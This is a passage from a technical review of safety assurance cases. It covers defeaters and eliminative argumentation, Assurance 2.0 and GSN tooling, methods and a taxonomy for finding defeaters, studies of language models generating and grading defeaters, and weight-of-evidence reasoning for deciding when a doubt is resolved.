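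### Ruling out every reason on a list

An exact defeater near the top of a case turns the case into an eliminative argument. The team attaches "the light is not OK" to the claim that the light is OK, lists the ways the light could be faulty, and refutes each of them. In a larger case, the team would divide "the system is unsafe" into possible reasons, and keep dividing those until it reached reasons it could test. For example, the software might crash with a runtime exception, which code analysis could rule out.

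Strictly, this proves that the system is not unsafe. Classical logic treats "not unsafe" as equivalent to "safe", but intuitionistic logic, which requires a direct construction for every conclusion, does not. Bloomfield and Rushby thought the intuitionistic standard too onerous to check at every step, so they settled for classical logic and an informal preference for positive arguments.

A more practical difficulty concerns the list. Suppose that it contains three reasons, A, B and C. A disjunctive block has this form:

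*if A or B or C is true, then the system is unsafe.*

This is useful to someone who wants to show that the system is unsafe, since one true reason is enough. Someone who wants to show that it is not unsafe needs the converse:

*if the system is unsafe, then A or B or C is true.*

This is the completeness condition. Without it, a team could refute A, B and C and still have an unsafe system because of a reason D that nobody listed.

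No step in the published rules uses the completeness condition. A claim on a disjunctive block is true if the sideclaim and any subclaim are true, and "otherwise it is unsupported". When A, B and C are all false, "the system is unsafe" is therefore unsupported. Because it is also the exact defeater of the top claim, the top claim is unsupported too. By these rules, an electrician who had ruled out every fault in the bulb, the switch and the wiring would not have shown that the light is OK. Similarly, in the two-level example, even if the team went on to refute the possibilities about the switch and the wiring, the exploratory defeater would remain unsupported and would still block the top claim.

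This appears to be deliberate. Bloomfield and Rushby state that only contrary evidence or an exact defeater can make a claim false. When Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules into a logic program, they likewise provide no way for a decomposition to make a conclusion false. This is because they are cautious about denying the antecedent, since in general it is wrong to infer "not unsafe" from the absence of A, B and C. They note that the inference is valid if the implication holds in both directions, but they give the software no way to record that it does.

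One repair would be to add a rule that the parent claim is false if every subclaim is false and a true sideclaim states that the list of subclaims is complete. A team can also use the existing rules by attaching a second exact defeater, "the light is OK", to "the light is not OK", and supporting it with the ordinary claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. True values then pass upward and the two negations cancel out, leaving the original positive case with two extra boxes on top.

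That result also shows how close the two kinds of argument are. "If the system is unsafe, then A or B or C is true" is logically equivalent to "if A, B and C are all false, then the system is safe", and a positive case that decomposes safety over hazards depends on the same implication. An eliminative argument may lead people to look harder for a fourth reason the system could be unsafe, but it still needs the same sideclaim that the list is complete.

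A disjunctive block can also mislead in the other direction. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety, yet they list "A is not working safely" as a sufficient reason to call the system unsafe. Taken literally, this is wrong because B can take over. It makes sense only if the system depends on A alone. Their example shows why, as they warn in a footnote, deriving a negative case from a positive one needs careful justification.

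Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that nobody can know whether a list of hazards is complete. They say a team that decomposes over hazards is really claiming that it knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. They would support the sideclaim with evidence that competent people diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Diemert and colleagues gave a similar answer for eliminative argumentation.

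Where they can, Bloomfield and Rushby would also take the list from specialists. They discuss an example by the NASA engineer Michael Holloway, in which a father has to decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case for Tim has four parts: he meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life at the moment is likely to make him drive worse than usual. These seem reasonable, but the choice of these four needs to be justified. Bloomfield and Rushby would justify it with a separate "theory" of how safely young men drive. Experts would build the theory from statistics and known risk factors, and many cases could share it. The father would then only have to check that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

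This works best when there is already a record to study. Young drivers have had many accidents, so a list of causes can draw on experience. For a new kind of system, the sideclaim would depend mainly on how thorough the search was, and evidence of a careful search is weaker than evidence that nothing was missed.

### GSN and the software

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) added a similar feature to GSN, a "dialectic extension" for challenges to an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues compare it with their own scheme. In GSN, a challenge is a special kind of arrow that can point at a box or another arrow, and a large X marks a refuted goal or link. GSN has no counterpart to "unsupported", and it does not formally separate exploratory from exact defeaters, although a writer can get the effect of either.

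The main difference is how a successful challenge affects the rest of the case. The GSN standard calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and says the team will more likely redraw that part of the argument. It also lets the team decide whether to keep old challenges in the finished diagram.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer their own rules, but they admit in a footnote that no rule for spreading doubt can be beyond dispute. Their rules spread doubt only upward. If a block near the top misstates what the system has to do, though, the doubt arguably affects everything below it, since the team has been proving the wrong claim. An expert with a GSN diagram could allow for this, and could also decide that a doubt about one cooling pump leaves the plant's safety case intact. But someone has to remember to make these judgments, and a team in a hurry could leave a goal near the bottom challenged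 while the top goal looks untouched. The automatic rules of Assurance 2.0 prevent this.

Engineers can use either approach in ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases. In October 2022, Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality* announced support for GSN Version 3 and Assurance 2.0. According to Adelard, the program can show which parts of a case someone has challenged or defeated, and keeps comments that users have addressed and hidden.

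Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed Clarissa, which adds tools to ASCE. These tools can check that the pieces of an argument fit together, build parts of a case from templates and carry estimates of confidence up the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby say on their project page that Clarissa can also use a language model to translate claims into logic, then test them for consistency and some kinds of completeness.

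It is less clear whether Clarissa can apply all the rules for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in their report of 28 May 2024 that the software did not yet support refutational reasoning, which deals with false claims. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in an expanded version of a September 2024 paper that a "validity plugin" could evaluate arguments with defeaters by the three-valued method. They had already written this in a revision of their confidence report dated 6 May 2024, three weeks before the report that said refutational reasoning was unsupported, so the statement in the expanded paper may not reflect a later change to the software. Their project page now lists defeaters among the things that Clarissa supports, but gives no details about false values. The plugin probably handles at least the most important rule, that an unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. A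 team that wants to argue by elimination should test what the software does when every reason on a list is false.

People still have to judge whether a defeater bears on the claim it points to, whether a written justification is any good, and whether a residual risk is tolerable. The software assumes that every reasoning step is sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this default over a checkbox for each step because a defeater records why someone disagrees. With this default, a weak case can pass the validity check if all its boxes connect and nobody has raised a doubt.

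## Finding the defeaters

The rules for handling a doubt apply only after somebody has raised it. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* noted in 2023 that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant defeater. Assurance 2.0 does not guarantee this either. Two teams could follow the same rules and produce very different cases because one searched harder.

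Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that some organisations look for defeaters once, while others return several times to the parts of the case that seem riskiest. The search relies heavily on the judgement and creativity of safety analysts, who are as prone to confirmation bias as anyone else.

### Going through the case piece by piece

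The most direct method is to go through the case and question every part of it. Suppose the makers of a small drone claim that its battery has enough charge for an eight-minute flight, and their evidence is a log of the power it used in two one-minute flights. (Gohar and colleagues have a similar example.) A reviewer can question each part of this argument:

- What would make the claim false? A strong headwind could drain the battery before the drone gets back.
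- What would make the evidence invalid? The battery monitor may be badly calibrated.
- When would the reasoning step fail? Two short flights may not show how the battery behaves when it is nearly empty.

Asking what a claim's words mean can also reveal defeaters. For example, "enough charge for an eight-minute flight" might or might not include a reserve for a second attempt at landing.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe a fuller review from the GSN standard, which builds on Tim Kelly's work. It has four stages:

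1. Understand the argument, by linking each claim to the evidence for it.
2. Check the structure for circular arguments, claims without support and evidence with no clear role.
3. Check that the wording is complete and clear enough for an outsider.
4. Criticise the argument, by asking whether the premises together are enough for the conclusion, and attach defeaters where they are not.

The last stage takes the most effort and knowledge of the system, and reviewers may never properly reach it. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly compared extracting the argument from such a file to "industrial archaeology". Reviewers who have to do this may end up commenting only on the presentation.

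Going through the case also tends to miss hazards that nobody thought of, because they have no box to question. The closest thing to one is the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete, but rereading that claim rarely suggests what is missing. A team therefore needs ways to bring in ideas from outside the case.

### Hazard analysis applied to the argument

Safety engineers already have methods for finding out how a design could go wrong, and a team can try the same methods on an argument. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants, a group takes each part of a design and combines it with guide words such as "no", "less" and "other than". For a pipe, "no flow" leads the group to ask what could block it. For the drone's flight log, the guide words might produce these doubts:

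| Guide word | Question about the evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No | Is anything missing? | But the log omits flights that the pilot cut short |
| Less | Is there too little of it? | Unless two minutes of flying are too few to reveal a weak battery |
| Part of | Does it cover only some conditions? | Unless both flights took place in calm weather |
| Other than | Is it about something else? | But the log comes from a different model of battery |
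| Late | Has anything changed since? | Unless the battery has aged since the flights |

Five guide words and 500 boxes would give 2,500 questions, so a team needs to decide where to start. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a component could fail and trace the consequences, could help. To apply it to an argument, they would suppose that one box is wrong and follow the arrows upward to see which claims lose support. This works less well in Assurance 2.0, where almost any unsupported claim blocks the top claim, so the team would have to rank the boxes another way, such as by how serious an accident could be if the claim were false.

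Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to its possible causes. For an argument, the unwanted event would be that the top claim is false even though every box looks sound.

Gohar and colleagues distinguish the search for defeaters from hazard analysis. They write that a fault tree identifies events that lead to a hazard, whereas defeaters concern weaknesses in the argument. However, Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, observe that some published defeaters are simply failure conditions, such as a loss of power. They ask whether looking for defeaters adds to safety analysis or replaces it, and how much it adds for its cost.

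The headwind example shows why this is hard to answer. It is a rebutting defeater, since it would make the claim about the battery false, but engineers would also expect to find it in the drone's hazard log. If it is already there, writing it out again gains little. If it isn't, the more important discovery is that the hazard analysts overlooked wind, because they may have overlooked other things for the same reason. The team could sensibly check such doubts against the hazard log first, then spend most of its search on questions the log doesn't cover, such as whether the evidence is valid and whether the log itself is complete.

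### Past incidents and workshops

Past incidents provide real counterexamples. For each accident or near miss with a similar system, a team can ask which claim in its own case would be false if the same thing happened to its system. If it finds one, it can then ask whether the evidence supporting that claim would have revealed the problem in advance. If no claim would be false, the incident is a defeater for the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. The duct rupture on Nimrod XV227 in 2004 would have led a team working this way to hazard H73 before the safety case was finished.

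Some accidents also reveal faults in an argument. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) mentions a major aviation accident that followed the failure of a low-altitude warning system, and cites research that blamed incomplete and flawed reasoning in the system's safety case. A team that relies on a similar system can compare that safety case with its own.

Incident records are short for new kinds of system, and they don't cover accidents that have not happened yet. People then have to think of counterexamples themselves, as reviewers of an AI safety case have done.

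Workshops can help find defeaters because they bring in people who know things the writers don't. For the drone, they might include a pilot, the technician who charges the batteries, and someone from another project who will ask what "enough charge" means. The wording of the question also matters. BlackBerry QNX reversed the usual question by asking its engineers why the product might not be safe.

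Participants should probably write down their doubts separately before discussing them, since otherwise the most senior person in the room may set the direction. Separate lists have another advantage, which is that their overlap gives a rough idea of how much everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way, and software engineers have borrowed the method for bugs. With two lists, the estimate is

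*total ≈ (doubts on the first list × doubts on the second list) ÷ doubts on both lists.*

Suppose one group lists 20 doubts, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25 different doubts, so about five may remain. The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every doubt is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be true, because colleagues share blind spots and both groups will tend to miss the subtle doubts, so the real total is probably higher. Still, very little overlap between the lists is a good reason to keep searching.

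### Seven categories of real-world defeater

A checklist can remind people of doubts raised about other systems. Gohar and colleagues built one from published assurance cases. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers from 2004 to 2024, then followed citations to find more. Many of the papers contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. The search, together with arguments the team had written for its own work on small drones, produced six safety arguments from ten papers.

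Two of the researchers then independently read the defeaters and labeled each new kind, a technique called open coding. They compared their labels and merged those that overlapped, which left seven categories. The examples below all come from their arguments about drones.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Faulty reasoning | Two one-minute flights are taken to show that the battery will last for eight minutes |
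| Contextual | Faults, human errors and surroundings that differ from what the case assumes | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | Data, tests or measurements that do not justify trust | The tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulent wind |
| Requirements | Missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
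| Structural | Weaknesses in the design, such as a lack of redundancy | An electrical short damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Somebody jams the communications system |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, random variation and unknown risks | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The first category has 18 types, which Gohar and colleagues took from a 2006 taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, while the adversarial category has only one, malicious intent. One of the 18 is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well, which closely resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Gohar and colleagues call this the gambler's fallacy, which usually means the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, but the name hardly matters if it helps a reviewer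 notice the weak argument.

The categories also overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't match the SEI's three kinds of defeater. For example, the doubt about turbulent wind is in the evidence category, but in the SEI's terms it is undercutting rather than undermining, because the tests covered too little even if their results were accurate. Contextual defeaters are mostly ordinary hazards, the kind that led Graydon and Lehman to ask what defeaters add to safety analysis.

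The taxonomy has had little testing as a checklist. Gohar and colleagues applied it to a new assurance case of their own, for a system that decides whether drones may fly, but many of their examples also concerned drones. They left user studies for later, so it is unclear whether people who have the list find more defeaters than people who don't. They also warn that fixed categories could make analysts less creative. Analysts can reduce this risk by searching freely first and then using the seven categories to look for anything missing.

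### Early tests with language models

A language model can write a long list of objections in seconds, so it is an obvious tool for finding defeaters. Early research concentrated on OpenAI's GPT models.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Eight were about the structure of the diagrams, seven were about the meaning of their parts, and seven asked for samples, such as a claim and a defeater that rebuts it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the team compared to an A grade.

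The team left finding defeaters in an actual case for later work, so despite the paper's title, the result shows only that the model could answer questions about the notation. Graydon and Lehman object to quizzes of this kind because the answers are in manuals available online. A student who can define an undercutting defeater perfectly could also still overlook the one that matters in a particular case.

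The 2024 study by Gohar and Lutz was closer to the real task. They tested GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. The first concerned the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The second was a new case about a drone's battery, with six claims and 20 defeaters. They prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, without any information about the system.

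Two researchers compared the output with the existing defeaters. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched over a third. It missed 17 altogether, fewer than 15%. Several of these were doubts about an assumption hidden in the claim. For instance, one claim about the collider was that the protection system would respond to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, but not the model, had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal with a similar frequency could give a false reading.

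Gohar and Lutz also asked the model for more defeaters for the battery case and judged five of them new and reasonable. One was that the drone might have to return to a missed waypoint. Another was that it might have to dodge repeated interference, and the model gave bird attacks as an example. Birds attack drones fairly often, so this defeater was useful, although a search of incident reports might also have found it.

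Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters caused by budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz did not report how many suggestions they had to read to get the matches or the five new ideas. That number matters because a longer list will naturally match more of the known defeaters.

### AI-supported eliminative argumentation

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a larger test by researchers from the University of Toronto, the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs and other organisations. They used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases. One case again covered the protection system at CERN, and the other covered an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

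Viger begins with the question of what makes a defeater useful. He compares two suggestions about the cruise control. The first is that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case that undermines one of its claims. This is true of any case and gives an engineer nothing to investigate. The second is that the case doesn't consider incorrect inputs from sensors, and so the test objectives under a particular claim may be incomplete. An engineer can open the test plan and check. (By this standard, one example in the taxonomy is also of little use, namely that "an unforeseen phenomenon" might cause a drone to misidentify obstacles.)

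The researchers therefore required each suggestion to state what was wrong, where in the case the problem was, and why it mattered. Human reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*). In one suggestion, GPT-4 objected that the CERN case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. The problem and its location each scored 2, but the explanation scored 1 because it said only that the detection system might fail.

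About 52% of the suggestions gave concrete information in all three parts. Only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Many of the others were too vague in at least one part.

In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases. They found the suggestions clear and easy to review, and added about 32% of them to their cases. They considered the tool especially useful for checking their work after going through the case themselves. About 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. Viger concludes that the two complement each other.

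These results are encouraging, particularly because the practitioners chose which suggestions to use. But when only the model suggested a defeater, the eight busy participants may have thought of it later, or considered it too minor to write down during the study. Adding a defeater to a case shows that an engineer considered it worth answering, but not that the doubt was justified or that anyone changed the system because of it.

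Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of language models because a defeater invented by the model creates unnecessary doubt, which an engineer can investigate and dismiss. If the model instead invents a fact while writing the positive argument, people may believe that a car has a sensor that it lacks. Critical Systems Labs has since added the feature to Socrates, its software for assurance cases.

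The search for defeaters also has to continue when a system changes. Viger's group has tried using language models to identify which parts of a case an update affects. In preliminary tests, this worked for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. Such changes are easier to trace than the addition of a new sensor, which requires deciding which old doubts might need to be reopened.

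### Grading the suggestions automatically

Human reviewers often disagree about which suggestions are good. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this disagreement in the ratings from Viger's project, where they counted 172 defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the cruise control, two reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 explanations, or 56%. Because both gave mostly 2s, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero.

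| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed most about the location, which they could judge largely by checking whether the suggestion names a box. They agreed much less about whether the reason was good, which makes the 52% figure less reliable, since different reviewers might have given a different figure.

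Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters. It used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers that represent its meaning. Simple classifiers learned to predict the scores from these numbers, and some versions also used the defeater's position in the case. They trained the program mostly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on. The program scored the "what" and "why" parts of 92 defeaters for which the reviewers had disagreed about at least one part.

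The main result, an average F1 score of 0.84, sounds better than it is. (F1 combines the proportion of a program's answers that are right with the proportion of right answers that it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The program evidently got credit for matching either reviewer, because its scores against one reviewer at a time were only 0.32 to 0.76, depending on the version. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other gave a 2, either answer would count as correct.

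The best overall version gave the top score of 2 in 169 of its 184 ratings (two for each of the 92 defeaters), while the two reviewers gave that score 102 and 125 times. Using this version as a filter would save an engineer very little reading, because it would pass about nine in ten suggestions.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program agreed with the reviewers better than the reviewers agreed with each other. This is true for most of the comparisons, but the researchers had selected these defeaters because the reviewers disagreed, so agreement between reviewers was bound to be poor. The program's kappa with each reviewer ranged from −0.09 to 0.34 for the two parts. The researchers present the program as a way to make grading more objective. It would certainly make grading more consistent, since fatigue doesn't affect it, but it was trained on human scores and can't independently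 determine whether a doubt is justified.

### Language models as reviewers of whole cases

Yu and colleagues had language models perform the four-stage GSN review on complete cases. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released between May 2024 and May 2025. The cases came from published papers and covered a lane management system for cars, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, a messaging server, and part of Baidu's self-driving software.

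Each prompt gave either a plain instruction, an instruction with detailed steps, or the same steps with a worked example. Yu and colleagues ran every combination of model, case, stage and prompt five times, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher, following guidelines agreed with a colleague, rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 on how informative, coherent and useful it was.

The last stage, in which the models had to criticise the argument and propose defeaters, matters most here. When the prompt included steps and an example, the average ratings were excellent for informativeness, from 1.1 to 1.3, but only 3.0 to 3.55 for usefulness. Across all three prompts, the average usefulness rating ranged from 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1 to 4.55 for GPT-4o. The reviews evidently contained much detail that would not have helped the cases' writers. In the other stages, for example, the models complained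 about missing documents that the researchers had not given them.

DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the Baidu case used the same test logs to support two claims. It generated the defeater that the logs might not cover both the design of the software and its operation. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to read the logs to find out whether it exposes a flaw.

Yu and colleagues had no list of correct answers for the reviews as a whole, but people had already noticed structural errors in two of the cases, such as different claims with the same label and claims without support. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels but sometimes missed the rest, and they overlooked some of the unsupported claims. In the pump case, two claims were labeled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second had support, but Gemini reported that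 both lacked evidence.

Newer models would probably find more duplicate labels and write better reviews, but a higher usefulness rating would still reflect one researcher's opinion of what would help.

### What the studies leave untested

Most of these results measure either how plausible a suggestion seems to an expert or how well it matches a defeater people had already written. Neither measure shows that a model found a real flaw that people had missed. The five new defeaters for the drone and the 30% that only the model suggested in Viger's study come closest, but the researchers judged whether each doubt was worth raising and did not check whether the argument or the system was actually at fault.

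Graydon and Lehman reached a similar verdict in their survey of 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Six proposed using models to generate defeaters, and eight described some test of how well a proposed use worked. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the 14 had demonstrated that the tools were effective. Their survey predates the papers by Yu and Rohlinger, but those papers don't provide the missing evidence either.

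Graydon and Lehman object that a model may repeat examples from its training data, since many of the test cases came from papers published before that data was collected. This is a serious problem for any test based on matching a known list. It applies less to the drone battery case, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written it, and GPT-3.5 did about as well on it as on the CERN case. But people have written about drone batteries for years, so the model could have picked up the common problems without seeing that case. Graydon and Lehman also object that the test cases are small academic examples. The two in Viger's project are more realistic, with 317 and 506 boxes, although a complete case for an aircraft would have far more.

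Graydon and Lehman also ask what the tools should be compared with. If a model has learned common patterns of doubt, researchers could put those patterns in a checklist for people to use instead. A fair comparison would need a case whose flaws became known only after the model's training data ended, perhaps because of an accident. Some teams would search the case for flaws with a model, others with a checklist such as the seven categories, and others with neither, all for the same number of hours. The researchers could then count the real flaws each team found and measure the time it spent on false leads.

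### The cost of weak suggestions

Generating defeaters with a model takes almost no effort, but somebody has to read them. Suppose a model suggests four defeaters for each box in a case with 500 boxes, and an engineer needs two minutes to judge each one. Reading all 2,000 suggestions would take about 67 hours. If the engineer accepts 32%, as the practitioners in Viger's study did, 640 defeaters go into the case, and each of them then needs an answer. The work might be well worth doing if one of them prevents an accident, but the published studies give no basis for estimating how likely that is.

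The reading also takes attention from other work. Graydon and Lehman doubt that a model will cut costs, because the hard part of assurance is thinking, which a model can't do for the engineers. They add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer who has just rejected 50 poor suggestions may reject the good one that follows, which weakens Viger's argument that false doubts lead only to excessive caution. A team may also mistake a long list for a thorough search and stop looking.

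Some of this effort is avoidable. The practitioners' experience suggests that people should look for defeaters themselves before consulting the model, which also keeps its list from limiting their own ideas. They could then ask it only about the parts of the case where a mistake would be most dangerous, rather than every box, and discard any suggestion that doesn't say what is wrong, where and why.

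Teams that use Assurance 2.0 have a further reason to be selective, because a single unresolved defeater can block the top claim. A model with permission to edit the diagram could add hundreds of defeaters in a minute. It would be safer to keep its suggestions in a separate list until a person has read them, and to record the reason for each dismissal.

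## Deciding whether a defeater has been eliminated

A defeater accepted into an assurance case needs an answer. A closed circle or a status of "refuted" means only that the team thinks it has one. A good answer relies on evidence that would have looked different if the defeater had been true.

Suppose the defeater is that patients misread the markings on the keypad, and the team responds with a trial in which 20 patients each entered a setting correctly. If none of those settings used the keys that people might confuse, the patients would probably have succeeded even with badly marked keys, so the trial is little evidence against the defeater.

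### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest testing the weight of evidence with a measure that the mathematician I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

*Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]*

Here C is a claim and E is the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a team answering a defeater, C is the claim that the defeater is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and the evidence is irrelevant. A negative result means the evidence counts against the claim.

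The two trials below are invented. In both, the claim is that patients read the markings correctly, and the team initially thinks the defeater is as likely to be true as false.

| Trial | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) | Remaining probability of the defeater after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enter a few common settings | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 39% |
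| Patients enter settings that use every key, including the similar ones | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1.28 | 5% |

The keypad passes both trials. Passing the easy one does little to remove the doubt, because a keypad that patients misread would pass it 60% of the time. A well-marked keypad is equally likely to pass either trial, so the trials differ as evidence only in how likely a misread keypad is to pass, shown in the column for a false claim. A team that believes in its product has little reason to consider that probability unless someone asks for it.

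Tests meant to show that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability can have the same weakness. If the task is very hard, even a dangerous model might well fail it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer who notices that a test's task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

Few engineers already know these probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking experts how they would react to the evidence and converting their answers into rough numbers: 0.99 for "very confident", 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "surprised" and 0.01 for "very surprised". If an expert would be confident of a pass with good markings and surprised by a pass with bad markings, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Sometimes the team can instead measure the probability of a pass with bad markings. For example, it could print some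 keypads with deliberately confusing markings and count how many pass the trial.

A team might hope to make up for an easy trial by repeating it. Seven independent passes with a ratio of 1.6 would outweigh one pass with a ratio of 19. But if the easy settings never use the confusing keys, the trial will pass every time for the same reason, and the repeats are not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

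*P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)*

If the second trial is certain to pass once the first has, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the second trial adds no evidence. They therefore advise looking for evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first result. After a series of successful software tests, for example, static analysis usually adds more than another test of the same kind.

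Even a high ratio may not be enough to eliminate a defeater that was very likely to begin with. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that always detects a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a ratio of 10, but if only 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. People who try this problem give an average answer of 85%, perhaps because they report how strongly the evidence points to the disease and overlook how rare it is. The same mistake could lead a team to close a defeater too early. If patients had already misread a nearly identical keypad, the team might think the defeater 95% likely, and a pass with a ratio of 19 would only lower that to 50%.

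Evidence can also count against the claim it seems to support. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Someone picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times more likely in the world with the white raven, so it is evidence against "all ravens are black". An engineering team could misread evidence in a similar way by citing 1,000 faults that a safety monitor caught as evidence that none will get past it. If a reliable system would have produced only a few faults, the long list also suggests that there are many more faults the monitor could miss.

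Bloomfield and Rushby advise against a rigid numerical criterion. They would let a team experiment with numbers to find a suitable threshold, or think through the comparison informally. Their own example shows why a threshold has to suit the measure. When an expert moves from neutral to confident, John Maynard Keynes's measure, the logarithm of P(C | E) ÷ P(C), gives 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But a claim that starts at 0.5 can't score more than 0.30 on this measure, even if the evidence proves it. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the expert's change and has no upper limit, so it is easier to use for comparing answers to defeaters.

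### What each outcome requires

To refute a defeater, the team has to show that it is false. Finding no evidence for it refutes it only if a proper search would have found some had the defeater been true. For instance, an incident database with no reports of misread keys is weak evidence that keys aren't misread if patients seldom notice their mistakes or don't know how to report them.

To sustain a defeater, a team needs an equally sound argument that it is true. The team rarely needs that argument before acting, because under Assurance 2.0's rules an unexamined defeater blocks the top claim just as a sustained one does. If changing the markings costs less than another trial, the team can change them straight away.

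After changing the design, the team needs to show that the change worked. The quick way is to mark the defeater "addressed" and add a note. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a more thorough way, which is to rework the argument that sustained the defeater into one that refutes it for the new design. For example, if patients misread the old keys in a trial, the team can repeat that trial with the new keys. A pass would be strong evidence, because the same trial detected the problem with the old keys.

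The third outcome is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. To do this, the team has to show that the risk of leaving it open is small enough, but doesn't have to show that the defeater is false.

### When a doubt may remain

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a team to accept a residual doubt only if the likelihood that the team is wrong to accept it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern.

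As an invented example, suppose the keypad trial left out people with an eye condition that affects one patient in 5,000. The team assumes pessimistically that these patients would enter one setting in ten wrongly. If they use the device as often as everyone else, their mistakes would make up about one in every 50,000 entries. On a heating pad that switches itself off at a safe temperature, the worst result might be discomfort, and the team could reasonably accept the doubt. On a morphine pump, the same error could kill someone, so the team would have to add a dose limit, change the keys or run another trial.

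Likelihood and impact are easier to estimate for some doubts than for others. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system designed to survive two faults because past experience suggests that two is enough. A third fault is always possible, but failure records give some idea of how often it would happen. For static analysis alarms, a team can collect statistics on how often people wrongly dismiss them, but it can't easily tell what a missed bug would do. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider the worst case, in which every dismissed alarm was a real bug. Each bug might cause a failure very rarely, but together the bugs could cause failures far too often. Their remedy is to reduce the number of alarms that depend on human judgement, for example by using a better theorem prover or a different kind of analysis.

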